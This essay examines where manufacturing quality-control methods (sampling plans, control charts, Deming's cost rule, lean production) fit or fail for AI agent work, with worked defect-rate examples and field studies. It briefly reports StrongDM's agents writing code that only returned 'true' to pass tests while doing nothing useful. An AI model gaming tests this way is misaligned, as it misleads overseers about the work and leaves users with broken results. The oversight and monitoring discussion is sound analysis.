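# Where manufacturing quality analogies break down for AI agent work

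## Factory quality control and what it assumes

Quality control means keeping a product close to what its maker promised. Its statistical form dates from the 1920s, when engineers in the Bell telephone system began using sampling theory to decide which parts to check and when to adjust a machine. The methods spread through arms production in the Second World War and later through Japanese industry. By 2026 engineers and managers were proposing to apply them to the very different work of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, using tools such as a code editor or a company database. The same agent may summarise a contract, repair a billing script and draft a reply to a complaint within an hour.

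Factory quality control methods work because of certain facts about factories, and those facts may not hold for an AI agent. The facts are easiest to see with an ordinary machined part.

### The tools, on one machined shaft

Suppose a workshop turns steel shafts for electric motors, and the drawing asks for a diameter of 25.00 mm, plus or minus 0.02 mm. Any shaft between 24.98 and 25.02 mm passes. The drawing is the specification, and it defines what counts as a defect. A shaft of 25.03 mm is defective even if it would run well in its bearing. The textbook chapter *Acceptance Sampling* warns that "defect" in the technical sense means a failure to conform to specification, which need not be a defect in the everyday sense. In agent work, a defect is any way the finished work fails to meet its requirement.

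Inspection compares the shaft with the drawing. An inspector can measure the diameter or try the shaft in a go/no-go gauge, a fixed fitting that lets good shafts through and stops bad ones. A measurement gives more information than a pass or fail result. If successive shafts measure 25.010, 25.014 and 25.018 mm, the rising diameters suggest a problem before any shaft has failed. Many checks on an agent's work give only a pass or fail result.

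Checking every shaft is slow and expensive, and some tests destroy the item. Harold Dodge, a Bell Labs statistician who worked with Harry Romig, offered a compromise called acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a random sample from a lot (a batch of finished items judged together) and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, its first major use was testing bullets, where checking every one would have left none to use. A sampling plan sets the sample size and the number of failures allowed. In the example in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, the inspector checks 52 items and accepts the lot if no more than three fail.

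NIST stresses that the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether to accept a particular lot, not to estimate its quality. Wheeler (2014), in *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1*, calls every such judgement an extrapolation from measured to unmeasured product. Wheeler once came across a plant that made 2,400 pieces a minute and used a sample of six to accept or reject each half-hour's output of 72,000 pieces. Dodge wanted more than isolated decisions, and described a system in which inspection becomes stricter for more important characteristics and lighter for producers with good results.

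Sampling checks shafts that have already been made, whereas Walter Shewhart, a physicist in the same telephone group, worked on the process that makes them. According to *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008) in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, the company had found that workers who corrected a machine after every deviation could make its output more variable. Suppose each shaft a lathe cuts differs from the setting by a chance error *e*. If the operator moves the tool the same distance the other way after each shaft, the next shaft's error is its own chance error minus the previous one, *e*₂ − *e*₁. When the errors are independent and each has variance σ², this difference has variance 2σ², so the corrections raise the standard deviation by 41%.

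Shewhart sketched his remedy, the control chart, in a memorandum of 16 May 1924. It plots a process measure over time, with a centre line at the average and limits computed from past data, usually three standard deviations either side. If chance alone is at work and the measure follows a bell curve, about 0.27% of points fall outside those limits, by the figures in NIST's *What are Control Charts?*. A point outside is therefore a good reason to look for an "assignable cause", such as a worn tool or a bad delivery of steel. Otherwise the process is usually best left alone, although Shewhart also treated seven points in a row on one side of the centre line as a warning. He chose three standard deviations because, in his experience, this roughly balanced the cost of false alarms against that of missed problems.

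Control limits and tolerances are easy to confuse. If the workshop's diameters have a standard deviation of 0.005 mm, the control limits are 24.985 and 25.015 mm, which are inside the tolerance. A shaft of 25.017 mm is within tolerance but outside the control limits, so someone checks the lathe.

Control limits are less accurate for counts, such as defects or an agent's failures, than for measurements such as diameters. In NIST's worked example, a process that averages 0.8 defects per sample has an upper limit of 3.48. A sample from that process exceeds the limit by chance with probability 0.009, compared with a nominal risk of 0.001.

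W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who lectured on Shewhart's methods in Japan in 1950, put preventing defects ahead of detecting them. In *Deming's 14 Points for Management*, Hunter reproduces Deming's list of points for managers from his book *Out of the Crisis*. In the third point, Deming asked managers to stop depending on inspection by "building quality into the product in the first place". Built-in quality means preventing defects by changing how the work is done. On the shaft line, this might mean using a clamp that cannot hold the bar askew, or scheduling a tool change before wear begins to show. In the tenth point, Deming added that most causes of low quality belong to the system and are beyond the workers' power, so he thought exhorting workers was useless.

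### What each tool takes for granted

| Assumption | On the shaft line | Tools that lean on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Items are similar | One drawing, one machine program | Acceptance sampling, control charts, built-in quality |
| Defects are largely independent | One bad shaft does not make the next more likely | Control limits, Deming's cost rule (below) |
| The process is stable | This month's scatter resembles last month's | Control charts when used to predict, Deming's cost rule |
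| A specification settles what is a defect | A gauge gives the same answer to everyone | Inspection, and through it every other tool |
| The cost of an escaped defect is roughly known | A bad shaft means a known repair bill | Deming's cost rule, the choice of sampling plan |

Factory quality control assumes that the units in a lot are similar. The US federal rules on sampling plans, in the Code of Federal Regulations (*7 CFR Part 43*), require a lot's units to be of the same size, type and style, and made under essentially the same conditions. A random sample from a mixed lot still fairly represents the lot's overall defect rate. But inspectors accept or reject the lot as a whole, and that decision may not suit any of the units in a mixed lot. Preventing defects also depends on similarity, since a better clamp pays for itself only if the workshop keeps clamping the same kind of bar.

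Independence matters less for acceptance sampling than for control charts. Drawing shafts at random from a lot gives a fair sample even if all the bad ones came from a single mis-set tool. SQC Online's *About Control Charts* lists independent measurements among the charts' basic assumptions. If defects arrive in clusters, limits computed as though each defect occurred independently will be too narrow, and the chart will raise alarms over ordinary variation.

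A stable process is one whose results vary only within a range that can be predicted from past results. A control chart is partly a test for stability, so a manager can start one without knowing whether the process is stable. But Shewhart held that without this stability, which he called statistical control, it was logically impossible to predict future product. NIST's *Case Studies Introduction* says that for prediction, the data should behave like random drawings from a fixed distribution, with a fixed centre and spread. Only then do past results support probability statements about future ones.

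Deming's rule for when to inspect relies on nearly every assumption in the table. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) explains that a manager finds the break-even defect rate by dividing the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. If gauging a shaft costs $0.50 and an escaped bad shaft costs $100, the break-even rate is 0.5%. The workshop should check every shaft if the defect rate is higher than that and none if it is lower. The rule never calls for checking only a sample because, when defects arise independently at a known and constant rate, the shafts in a sample carry no information about the rest of the lot.

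Papadakis, who analysed several manufacturing cases in 1985, identified two critical assumptions of the rule: control charts monitor the process continuously, and no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. In several of his cases, the hoped-for improvement did not come over a long period, and every piece still had to be checked indefinitely. Baudin finds the formula "logically unimpeachable" but points out that its denominator, the cost of an escaped defect, is mostly damage to reputation, which is hard to quantify.

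### What an agent does, and why its output varies

*The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (Panigrahi, 2026) describes a plant floor where an agent may detect a failing bearing, write the work order, requisition the part and rearrange the production schedule without an operator. Software firms have gone further. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes a "software factory" that StrongDM, a maker of security software, announced in February 2026. Three engineers write specifications and test scenarios; agents write, test and ship the code, and no human reads it. At one point the agents produced code that only returned "true", which passed the tests but did nothing useful. StrongDM keeps its scenarios hidden from the agents. They describe how a customer would use the software, and StrongDM measures how often the software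 would do what that customer needed.

An agent may do two different things when given the same request twice. It runs on a language model, which produces text in small pieces. For each piece, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs can therefore differ from the first sentence. The differences tend to grow, because an early choice determines which file the agent opens or which search it runs, and the result affects every later step. The agent's surroundings, such as databases and search results, also change between runs. An operator can reduce the variation by setting the software to always pick the most probable piece, but this often does not eliminate it, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which piece ranks first when the probabilities are close.

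Parts cut on a lathe differ in diameter by a few thousandths of a millimetre, whereas two runs of an agent may consult different sources and reach opposite conclusions.

### The factory argument in recent essays

Deming's criticism of inspection appeals to programmers, who now receive AI-written code faster than they can read it. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026), written by Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, under the pen name apenwarr, starts from the rule of thumb that each layer of approval makes a job take ten times as long. Pennarun admits he knows no theoretical basis for it. By this rule, a 30-minute bug fix takes five hours if a colleague has to review it, and about a week if a design document needs approval first. An agent that writes the fix in three minutes saves little time in total.

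He argues that adding layers of review doesn't fix quality either. Two inspections that each catch 90% of defects should together miss only 1%, but each team relaxes because the other exists, and the people who make the product relax because both do. His remedy, taken from Deming, is to trace every defect to the conditions that allowed it and change those conditions. He writes that a reviewer's real job is to make each class of review comment unnecessary, as automatic formatters did for arguments about white space. He also warns against dropping reviews without a replacement.

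*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System* extends the argument from code to the safety of AI models. It is a community post with no official standing on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site. The post describes adversarial testing, evaluation suites and output filters as forms of inspection that are necessary but applied after the fault has formed. It proposes stabilising the model's internal states during training and use, and offers its author's own method for doing so. A reader replied that mature high-risk industries such as aviation use both design guarantees and later monitoring.

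Anand, in an undated post, draws on Dodge and Shewhart to ask how to inspect less without losing track of quality. He had been asked for AI-written local news for every postal district in Mumbai, which meant hundreds of items a day, each needing a person to verify it. He proposes measuring the error rate first (about 14% on average in one classification task he benchmarked), then checking risky items carefully and low-risk ones lightly, and verifying a random sample to see whether the rate changes. A second model can provide a cheap, imperfect check, since the errors of two models he compared had a correlation of only about 20%. He also repeats the warning against re-tuning a process after every defect. The method led him to decline one job, in which a client wanted personal information removed from 3 million images with no leaks. Anand said it couldn't be done, because even at 99.9% accuracy,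 3,000 images could still leak.

Panigrahi, whose company sells software to manufacturers, borrows the idea of control limits to decide when an agent should stop and ask. Low-risk, familiar actions go ahead, those in between wait for a quick confirmation, and risky or novel ones need a person to review them first. Panigrahi argues that too many checkpoints make oversight worse, because operators who must approve every reorder soon do so without thinking. He adds that plant managers should set the thresholds, since they know what a missed problem costs on their own line.

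### An agent with 1,000 tasks a week

Suppose an agent finishes 1,000 tasks a week. Of these, 900 are routine, with a defect rate of 1%, and 100 are novel, with a defect rate of 20%. On average, the week's lot will contain 29 defects, a rate of 2.9%. Nine will come from the routine tasks and 20, or about 69%, from the novel ones.

The result of Deming's cost rule depends on how the manager divides the work into lots. Suppose a check costs $5 and always finds the defect, repairs are free, and an escaped defect costs $100. Inspection then saves money only if the defect rate is above 5%. The week's work as a whole is below that rate, so under the rule, the manager inspects nothing. Escaped defects cost $2,900 on average, compared with $5,000 for checking everything. If the manager treats the novel tasks as a separate lot, their 20% defect rate justifies inspection. Checking those 100 tasks costs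 $500 and the 9 routine defects that escape cost $900, which reduces the week's total to $1,400. This saving requires knowing which tasks are novel before checking them.

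## Statistical theory: what sampling shows when tasks differ

A manager who cannot tell novel tasks from routine ones in advance can still check a random sample of the 1,000 tasks an agent did this week. Suppose the manager checks 50 and accepts the week's work only if none has a defect. A sample with no defects is evidence about those 1,000 tasks, but much weaker evidence about the tasks the agent will do next week.

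### Fifty checks and no defects

If a share *p* of the tasks are defective, a task picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*. In a large lot, each pick hardly changes the share of defects among the remaining tasks, so all 50 sampled tasks are sound with probability (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. At a defect rate of 1%, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. At 5% it is 7.7%. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines the customer's risk as the chance of accepting a lot that the customer would want to reject. For a customer who would want to reject a lot with 5% defects, that risk is 7.7%.

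The plan would also often reject good work. An agent with a 1% defect rate would fail it about two weeks in five, while one with a 2.9% rate would pass nearly one week in four. Allowing a few failures shifts the risk to the customer, because more bad work passes. NIST's example plan, which makes 52 checks and allows up to three failures, passes 99.8% of lots with 1% defects but also 74% of lots with 5%.

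Extra checks have diminishing returns. Chirico (2018) notes in *Using MIL-STD-105 As a Process Control Procedure* that, under the zero-defect plans in an aerospace standard, doubling the inspection does not double the protection. Increasing the checks from 50 to 100 raises the chance of rejecting a lot with 5% defects only from 92.3% to 99.4%. It also raises the chance of rejecting a lot with 1% defects from 39.5% to 63.4%, and the manager may not want to reject such a lot.

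In a small lot, each sound task that the manager sets aside leaves a higher share of defects among the rest, so the simple formula needs a correction. If a lot of *N* tasks contains *D* defects, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula. For 50 checks on a lot of 100 tasks with 5 defects, it gives 2.8% instead of 7.7%. For the week's 1,000 tasks with 29 defects, the correction is small, from 23.0% to 22.1%.

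The hypergeometric formula doesn't depend on how the defects arose, because the only chance involved is the manager's random draw. The 29 defects could be unrelated slips or could all come from one broken database connection.

### This week's tasks and next week's

A random sample therefore supports a valid estimate of this week's defect rate, however much the tasks vary and however strongly their errors are correlated. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, called this an enumerative study, which aims to find how many items on a definite list belong to a given class. One of his examples is testing samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. Another is the census used to allot seats in Congress. The allotment depends on how many people live in an area, not on why they live there.

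The standard error of such an estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), multiplied by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)) to allow for the size of the lot. At a true rate of 2.9%, 50 checks give a standard error of 2.3 percentage points and 200 checks give 1.1. If the manager checks all 1,000 tasks, there is no sampling error, only errors made in the checking itself.

This holds only if the list is complete and the draw is random. Deming thought that an error rate estimated from hand-picked cases is "worth no more than the reputation of the man that signs the report". An agent's log may leave out tasks that crashed halfway, and reviewers may choose tasks that look doubtful.

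Now suppose the manager wants to know whether the agent can work without review next week. Deming called this an analytic study, because the manager will act on the process and is interested in its future output. He wrote that even a complete check of last week's product is inconclusive for this purpose. Deming (1942) had made a similar distinction in *On a classification of the problems of statistical inference*, between predictions about a product that already exists and predictions about one that may not exist yet. Evidence for the second kind has to come from other output of the same or a similar process.

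In the 1975 paper, Deming describes a letter in which a large airline promised that nine aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. He asked how past tests could cover every condition the aircraft would meet. From then on, he required the engineers or lawyers on a project to specify in advance the range of stress that a test would cover, and to explain that the results held only within that range. He also worked with a railway that hauled iron ore pellets, where two years of tests had found little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight per car. The result was useful because the railway's engineers and accountants knew the railway well enough to be confident that the next year would be similar. Statistical theory could not have given them that confidence.

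The railway had what is usually called a stable process. In his foreword to Shewhart's *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939), Deming wrote that until a process reaches statistical control, the statistician's calculations "by themselves are an illusion if not a delusion". He added that predictions are soon tested in a factory that makes thousands of parts a month, but may take years to test on a farm. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a week is closer to the factory in this respect, as long as somebody keeps checking its work.

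Agent work may not be stable by default. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that users adapt to earlier responses, search sources change, tools create feedback loops and model updates may shift the responses. Many statistical guarantees require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the data would not change its probability. Xie argues that this is hard to justify for deployed language models. She proposes scoring each completed interaction, for example by whether the user had to correct the answer, and raising an alarm when recent scores differ too much from those in a reference period. The article is a position piece and reports no experiments. Its method needs a reference period in which the scores behaved predictably, and it detects a change only after some of the changed work exists.

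Deming accepted that a randomised comparison can establish, with a known chance of error, that two treatments differ under the conditions tested. A manager could assign this month's tasks at random to two agents and learn which did better on them. But predicting whether that agent will stay ahead next month requires a judgement about how similar the new tasks will be to this month's.

Deming also warned that averages and standard errors discard the order of the data. If all 29 defects occurred on Friday afternoon, the week's defect rate and its usual standard error would be the same as if the defects had been spread evenly from Monday to Friday. The difference matters a great deal for the manager's prediction. Deming recommended making simple plots of results in time order before using any formula.

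### The same agent with a different task mix

The overall defect rate can change even when the agent does not. In the example it is 2.9%, with novel tasks making up 10% of the work. If novel tasks grow to 30%, and the defect rates for routine and novel tasks stay at 1% and 20%, it becomes

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%.

The agent is as good at each type of task as before, but its overall defect rate has more than doubled. A control chart with limits three standard deviations from 2.9% would allow weekly rates between about 1.3% and 4.5%. A rate of 6.7% would therefore trigger a search for a cause, and the manager might waste a lot of time looking for it in the agent.

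A change in the task mix can also hide a real decline in quality, which is worse. Suppose the agent's defect rate on novel tasks doubles to 40% in the same month that novel tasks fall to 5% of the work. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or 2.95%, so the chart would show almost no change.

Sampling each task type separately fixes much of this. A random sample of 100 tasks contains only about 10 novel ones, and a defect rate estimated from those 10 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. If the manager checks 50 novel and 50 routine tasks instead, the standard error falls to 4 points for novel tasks and rises only from 1.0 to 1.4 points for routine ones. With a rate for each type, the manager can also predict the overall rate for any expected mix, and so could anticipate the 6.7%.

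This assumes that the rate within each type stays the same, but "novel" may cover very different tasks from one week to the next. Reviewers also have to sort the tasks before they know the results. If they label a task novel because the agent failed at it, the routine rate will look better than it is.

Deming also had a reason besides accuracy for separating types. He quoted Koller, a colleague at the University of Mainz, on testing the drug strophanthin for heart failure. Patients already taking digitalis respond badly to it, so Koller thought the average effect over all patients was not meaningful and that it was more important to find out who should not take the drug. Likewise, a manager can learn little from a 2.9% average about which tasks to give the agent. To find that out, Deming would advise deliberately choosing widely different conditions, even though such a sample no longer represents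 the week's work.

Separate samples give no information about a type of task that the agent has never done. Suppose that next week 10% of the work is tax filings, which are new to the agent, and the other 90% keeps its 2.9% defect rate. The overall rate could be anything from 2.6%, if every filing is sound, to 12.6%, if every filing is defective. More checks on the old tasks cannot narrow this range. Deming wrote that no statistical method can extrapolate outside the range studied, and that only knowledge of the subject can make that extrapolation. His paper includes a 1975 newspaper warning that the middle of pregnancy might be as vulnerable to harm as the early part, though routine drug tests left it out. For tax filings, the manager can ask a tax accountant where the agent is likely to go wrong, and have someone check every filing until there are enough results to estimate a defect rate.

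### Checks made in clusters

So far the manager has picked each task separately from the whole list. It is often quicker to open one client's folder and check the 50 tasks in it. But those tasks may share a template, a data source or an instruction that the agent misread, so if one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

The loss of information is straightforward to derive. Score each check 1 for a defect and 0 otherwise, so that each score has variance σ² = *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose any two checks in the same cluster of *m* have correlation ρ, and checks in different clusters have none. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

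*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If the checks were independent, the variance would be *m*σ². The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the estimated defect rate. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the number of independent checks that would be equally informative.

If 1,000 checks fall into 20 clusters of 50 and the intracluster correlation (ρ) is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8. The 1,000 checks then provide as much information as about 93 independent ones. At a defect rate of 2.9%, the standard error rises from 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points.

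More checks in the same folders would hardly help. With 20 folders and this correlation, the sample can never be worth more than 20/0.2, or 100, independent checks, however many tasks the manager opens in each folder. Spreading the same 1,000 checks over 200 folders, with five in each, reduces the design effect to 1.8 and makes the sample equivalent to about 556 independent checks.

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and finding the real value takes experiments. Some correlation arises from the task mix alone. If each folder contains a single type of task and one folder in ten is novel, the agent's errors on two tasks from the same folder have a correlation of about 0.12, even if errors within each type are independent. In clusters of 50, this gives a design effect of 6.7. Sampling the types separately removes this correlation, but not any that comes from a shared template or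 data source.

Drawing tasks at random from the full list avoids the problem when estimating this week's rate, but not when predicting next week's. Suppose the week's 1,000 tasks came from 20 clients with 50 tasks each, again with ρ = 0.2. A manager who checks every task knows this week's defect rate exactly. But the whole week gives only about as much information about the agent's long-run rate as 93 independent tasks would, because next week's clients will bring different templates and mistakes. Control limits that allow for this would run from zero to about 8.1%, instead of from 1.3% to 4.5%. The rise to 6.7% caused by the change in mix would fall within these wider limits, so it would be treated as ordinary variation.

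### Inspecting everything or nothing

Once the manager has estimated the defect rate, they can use Deming's cost rule to decide whether to inspect. The break-even rate is *k*₁/*k*₂, where *k*₁ is the cost of checking one item and *k*₂ is the extra cost if a defective one gets through. The manager inspects everything if the defect rate is above break-even and nothing if it is below.

If the manager checks a randomly chosen share *f* of the tasks, the expected cost per task is *fk*₁ + (1 − *f*)*pk*₂. This is a straight line in *f*, so the cost is lowest when the manager checks either no tasks (*f* = 0) or all of them (*f* = 1). Checking half the tasks costs the average of these two extremes. The cost of replacing a defective item makes no difference, since the manager pays it in either case.

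Deming, in *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, describes a television maker that tested every incoming integrated circuit at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit later cost 100 times as much as the test, so testing them all would save money only if more than 1% were defective. Only one or two in 10,000 were. The company therefore wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits, almost a tenth of the cost of making the set.

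If a review costs $5 and an escaped defect costs $200, the break-even defect rate is 2.5%. The agent's defect rate is 1% on routine tasks and 20% on novel ones, so under the rule the manager should inspect only the novel tasks. Applying the rule to the agent's overall rate of 2.9% would mislead the manager into inspecting the routine tasks too.

| Policy for the week | Review cost | Expected cost of escaped defects | Total |
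|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect nothing | $0 | $5,800 | $5,800 |
| Inspect everything | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Inspect only novel tasks | $500 | $1,800 | $2,300 |

With these defect rates and a $5 review, inspecting only the novel tasks is cheapest when an escaped defect costs between $25 and $500. Within that range, deciding by the overall average defect rate leads to inspecting either every task or none, and both cost more than inspecting only the novel ones.

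Factories have faced a version of this problem with parts from two suppliers of different quality. Deming advised keeping the two suppliers' parts apart and applying the rule to each, though he admitted this was difficult in some plants. He allowed the manager to treat the mixture as one process if both suppliers were stable and their parts came thoroughly mixed in a constant proportion. Users decide what to ask an agent for, so its task mix rarely stays constant.

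Deming used the term "state of chaos" for quality that swings widely and unpredictably around the break-even rate. In that state, a sample does give some information about the rest of its lot, and he recommended simple rules devised by Joyce Orsini, whose 1982 doctoral thesis dealt with this case. The rules call for no inspection if a defect costs less than 10 times as much as a check, and full inspection if it costs at least 1,000 times as much. In between, they call for checking 200 items, then accepting the rest if all 200 are sound and inspecting the rest if any is defective.

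For the agent, the ratio is 40, so the manager would check 200 tasks. In a week with 29 defects, a random sample of 200 would miss all of them only about one time in 700, so the manager would nearly always go on to inspect everything. Applying the rules to the 900 routine tasks alone hardly helps, because a sample of 200 would still find at least one of the nine defects about 90% of the time. Orsini's rules protect a manager who can't predict the defect rate, but a manager with a reliable rate for each task type can do much better.

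### Where agent work strains the rule

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a consultancy's guide to the rule, lists four assumptions: there is only one kind of part; someone tests the final product before it leaves; a defective part always makes that product fail and a good part never does; and replacements are available. Separating task types helps with the first, at least for familiar types. The others are harder to satisfy. A television with a bad circuit fails the test at the end of the line, but a contract summary with a missing clause may go straight to a client who does not notice. And if the manager reruns the task to get a replacement, the agent may repeat the error.

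The calculation also assumes that a check finds every defect. Deming doubted this for paperwork, where he thought a checker might find only half the errors, or two in three at best. If a check finds a share *d* of the defects, the break-even rate becomes *k*₁/(*dk*₂). When reviewers catch half of the agent's defects, the break-even rate rises from 2.5% to 5%. The overall defect rate of 2.9% is now too low to justify inspection, but the novel tasks, at 20%, are still worth reviewing.

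The correction matters for one of Deming's own examples, from the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank. A check cost 25 cents, an error corrected later cost $500, and about one transaction in 1,000 contained an error. Perfect checks would break even at an error rate of one in 2,000, so Deming recommended checking everything. If checkers find only half the errors, the break-even rate rises to one in 1,000, about the bank's actual rate, and checking everything would only just break even.

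For critical work, Deming preferred to have two people do the same calculation separately and let a machine compare the results. If each is wrong once in 1,000 times and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in a million times, and even then they will rarely make the same mistake. Two runs of the same agent use the same model and may misread the request in the same way. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, both would be wrong about once in 5,000 times, which is 200 times as often as with independent errors.

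Baudin noted that the cost of an escaped defect is hard to quantify even for manufactured goods. An agent that can send payments or delete files may cause losses with no typical size, in which case the average of past losses would be a poor guide to *k*₂. Because the rule depends on the ratio of the two costs, an error in *k*₂ matters as much as one in the defect rate. If an escaped routine defect actually costs $600 on average, the manager should check the routine tasks too.

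Deming told managers never to be without information, and to keep checking some of the incoming material even when the rule is to inspect nothing. For the routine tasks, this might mean 20 random checks a week, costing $100. The information builds up slowly. After ten weeks, the manager would expect to have found two defects if the rate was still 1%, and six if it had risen to 3%, which is above the break-even rate.

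## Field studies: factory methods in software, services and small-batch work

Software companies and hospitals adopted factory methods decades before they had AI agents to manage. Their work, like an agent's, varies from job to job, so their experience gives some indication of which methods still work outside factories.

### Software factories and six sigma

StrongDM announced a "software factory" in 2026, but System Development Corporation, a US company, had used the same name for its own in the 1970s. The earlier factory's managers wanted programmers to reuse tools and code from project to project. But programs written for one computer often would not run on another, and the factory didn't get enough work to keep going. Senior executives gave up on it when its main advocate moved to another division.

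Manufacturers often build quality models by collecting large amounts of data where workers repeat the same task, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Software Quality by Reusing Knowledge and Experience*. Software teams have less such data. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so programmers spend most of their time on something new.

Binder (1997) concluded in *Can a manufacturing quality model work for software?* that six sigma, a popular factory standard, does not work for software. Six sigma requires a maker to reduce variation until the tolerance limits are six standard deviations from the target. On the shaft line, where the tolerance is 0.02 mm either way, the standard deviation would have to fall from 0.005 mm to about 0.003 mm. A billing script has no measurement comparable to a shaft's diameter. A manager can count its defects, but the next script will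 differ in size and purpose, so the two counts have no common target to vary around.

Control charts have had more support. In a 2008 debate in the magazine *IEEE Software*, Raczynski and Curtis argued that software data violate the charts' assumptions, while Weller and Card defended their use on selected parts of the work. Code reviews are a natural candidate, since a large team does hundreds of them and can record the defects found per thousand lines. But a chart that covers every review mixes easy modules with hard ones, and limits wide enough for both may miss real problems in either. Sorting the reviews leaves fewer points on each chart. If a team does 60 reviews a year and sorts them into six kinds, each chart gets about ten points a year, but textbooks usually recommend at least 20 before calculating limits.

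### Lean methods at Wipro

In 2004 Wipro, a large Indian software services company, began trying lean production, a set of methods derived from Toyota's factories. Lean production specifies work closely so that problems show up quickly, and the people doing the work fix them. *Lean Principles, Learning, and Knowledge Work* (Staats, Brunner and Upton, 2011) gives several reasons to doubt that it would suit software. Unfinished software is hard to inspect, and a flaw in the overall design may appear only when the details are complete. Customers also change their minds during a project, whereas Toyota never has to turn a half-built car into a different vehicle. One of Wipro's telecoms clients switched its project to a different programming platform after the first phase.

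Staats and his co-authors compared 92 lean development projects with 1,111 others that Wipro completed between January 2005 and June 2007. The lean projects were larger, averaging 13,470 hours against 8,362. The researchers therefore also paired each lean project with an ordinary one that had the same business unit, contract type and end year, choosing the closest match on hours and duration. They could also match 65 of the lean projects on the amount of code.

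On average, the lean projects finished 4.9% ahead of schedule, compared with 0.8% for the others, and used 9.4% fewer hours than planned, compared with 4.8%. Their results also varied less. In the pairs matched on code size, the saving in hours was still statistically significant, but the difference in schedule was not (p = 0.57).

The evidence on quality is weaker. In acceptance testing, customers found an average of 0.13 defects per thousand lines of code in 50 lean projects and 0.37 in 474 others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The worst lean project had a rate of 0.93, compared with 21.5 for the worst of the others. A few very bad projects probably account for much of the gap in the averages, and the non-lean group was more likely to include such projects because it was nearly ten times as large.

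Wipro did not randomly assign projects to lean methods. Managers of lean and non-lean projects had similar performance ratings, which makes it less likely that better managers explain the results. Some managers adopted lean methods because their projects were already late, which would make the methods look worse than they were. Wipro also defined "lean" loosely. To qualify, a team needed about four hours of training, a good-faith effort and at least one documented technique.

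Wipro made the least progress in specifying individual tasks, which Staats and colleagues attribute to the lack of repetition. Specifying tasks did work where they repeated. One team built electronic forms for an insurer in many countries, and a standard procedure for all of them reduced defects and rework. Other gains came from finding problems earlier. The telecoms team tested the whole system every day and put the client's coding rules into the programmers' editing software, which flagged violations immediately. Another team followed a defect report from arrival to repair and found ten developers waiting for one tester. After the developers began testing each other's work, the number of defects each engineer processed rose from 1.3 to 2.0 a week.

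These last changes don't require projects to be alike. A manager could apply them to an agent by testing each step as the agent finishes it, to catch a misread instruction before the agent builds on it.

### Control, learning and three kinds of process

Hospitals have tried lean methods too, with disappointing results. *Lean Interventions in Healthcare* (Moraros, Lemstra and Nwankwo, 2016) reviewed 22 studies and found no significant association between lean methods and patient satisfaction or health outcomes. It found possible but inconsistent benefits for process measures such as patient flow, and a negative association with worker satisfaction.

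This may be partly because hospitals need several kinds of quality. Lillrank (2015) distinguishes clinical quality, process quality and the patient's experience. Process quality takes the care plan as its specification, so infections, medication errors and unplanned waits count as deviations that standard quality assurance can reduce. Lillrank would improve clinical quality through training, consultation and decision support. A hospital that carries out a care plan perfectly may still harm the patient if the plan is wrong. Similarly, an agent may misread a request and then carry out the wrong task without error.

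In *Distinguishing Control from Learning in Total Quality Management* (1994), Sitkin, Sutcliffe and Schroeder proposed a general theory that the right way to pursue quality depends on how uncertain the task is. When managers understand a task well, they should aim for control, by measuring results and reducing variation around a known method. When they don't, they need to learn, and strict control may prevent the experiments they would learn from. The paper doesn't test this theory. *Challenges to IS quality* (1997) made a related complaint that most approaches to quality in information systems concentrated too much on technical matters and control.

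When an agent has just started on a new type of task, learning would mean giving it varied cases and studying each failure in detail. A defect-rate target would help little at that stage, because nobody yet knows which cases are hard.

*The Quality of Standard, Routine and Nonroutine Processes* (Lillrank, 2003) classifies work by how the worker decides what to do. In a standard process, the worker checks that the input is acceptable and then takes the same action every time. In a routine process, the inputs are similar but not identical, so the worker assesses each one and chooses from a known set of actions. In a non-routine process, the worker has to interpret the situation before the options are clear. The table classifies three agent tasks this way and suggests a check for each.

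| Agent task | Kind of process | Typical defect | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the total from a supplier's fixed invoice form into the accounts | Standard | A wrong figure | Automatic comparison, with a control chart of errors |
| Read a complaint and offer a refund, a replacement or an apology | Routine | The wrong category of complaint, handled correctly | Random samples from each category |
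| Explain why sales fell in one region and recommend a response | Non-routine | A plausible answer based on a misunderstanding | Review by someone who knows the business |

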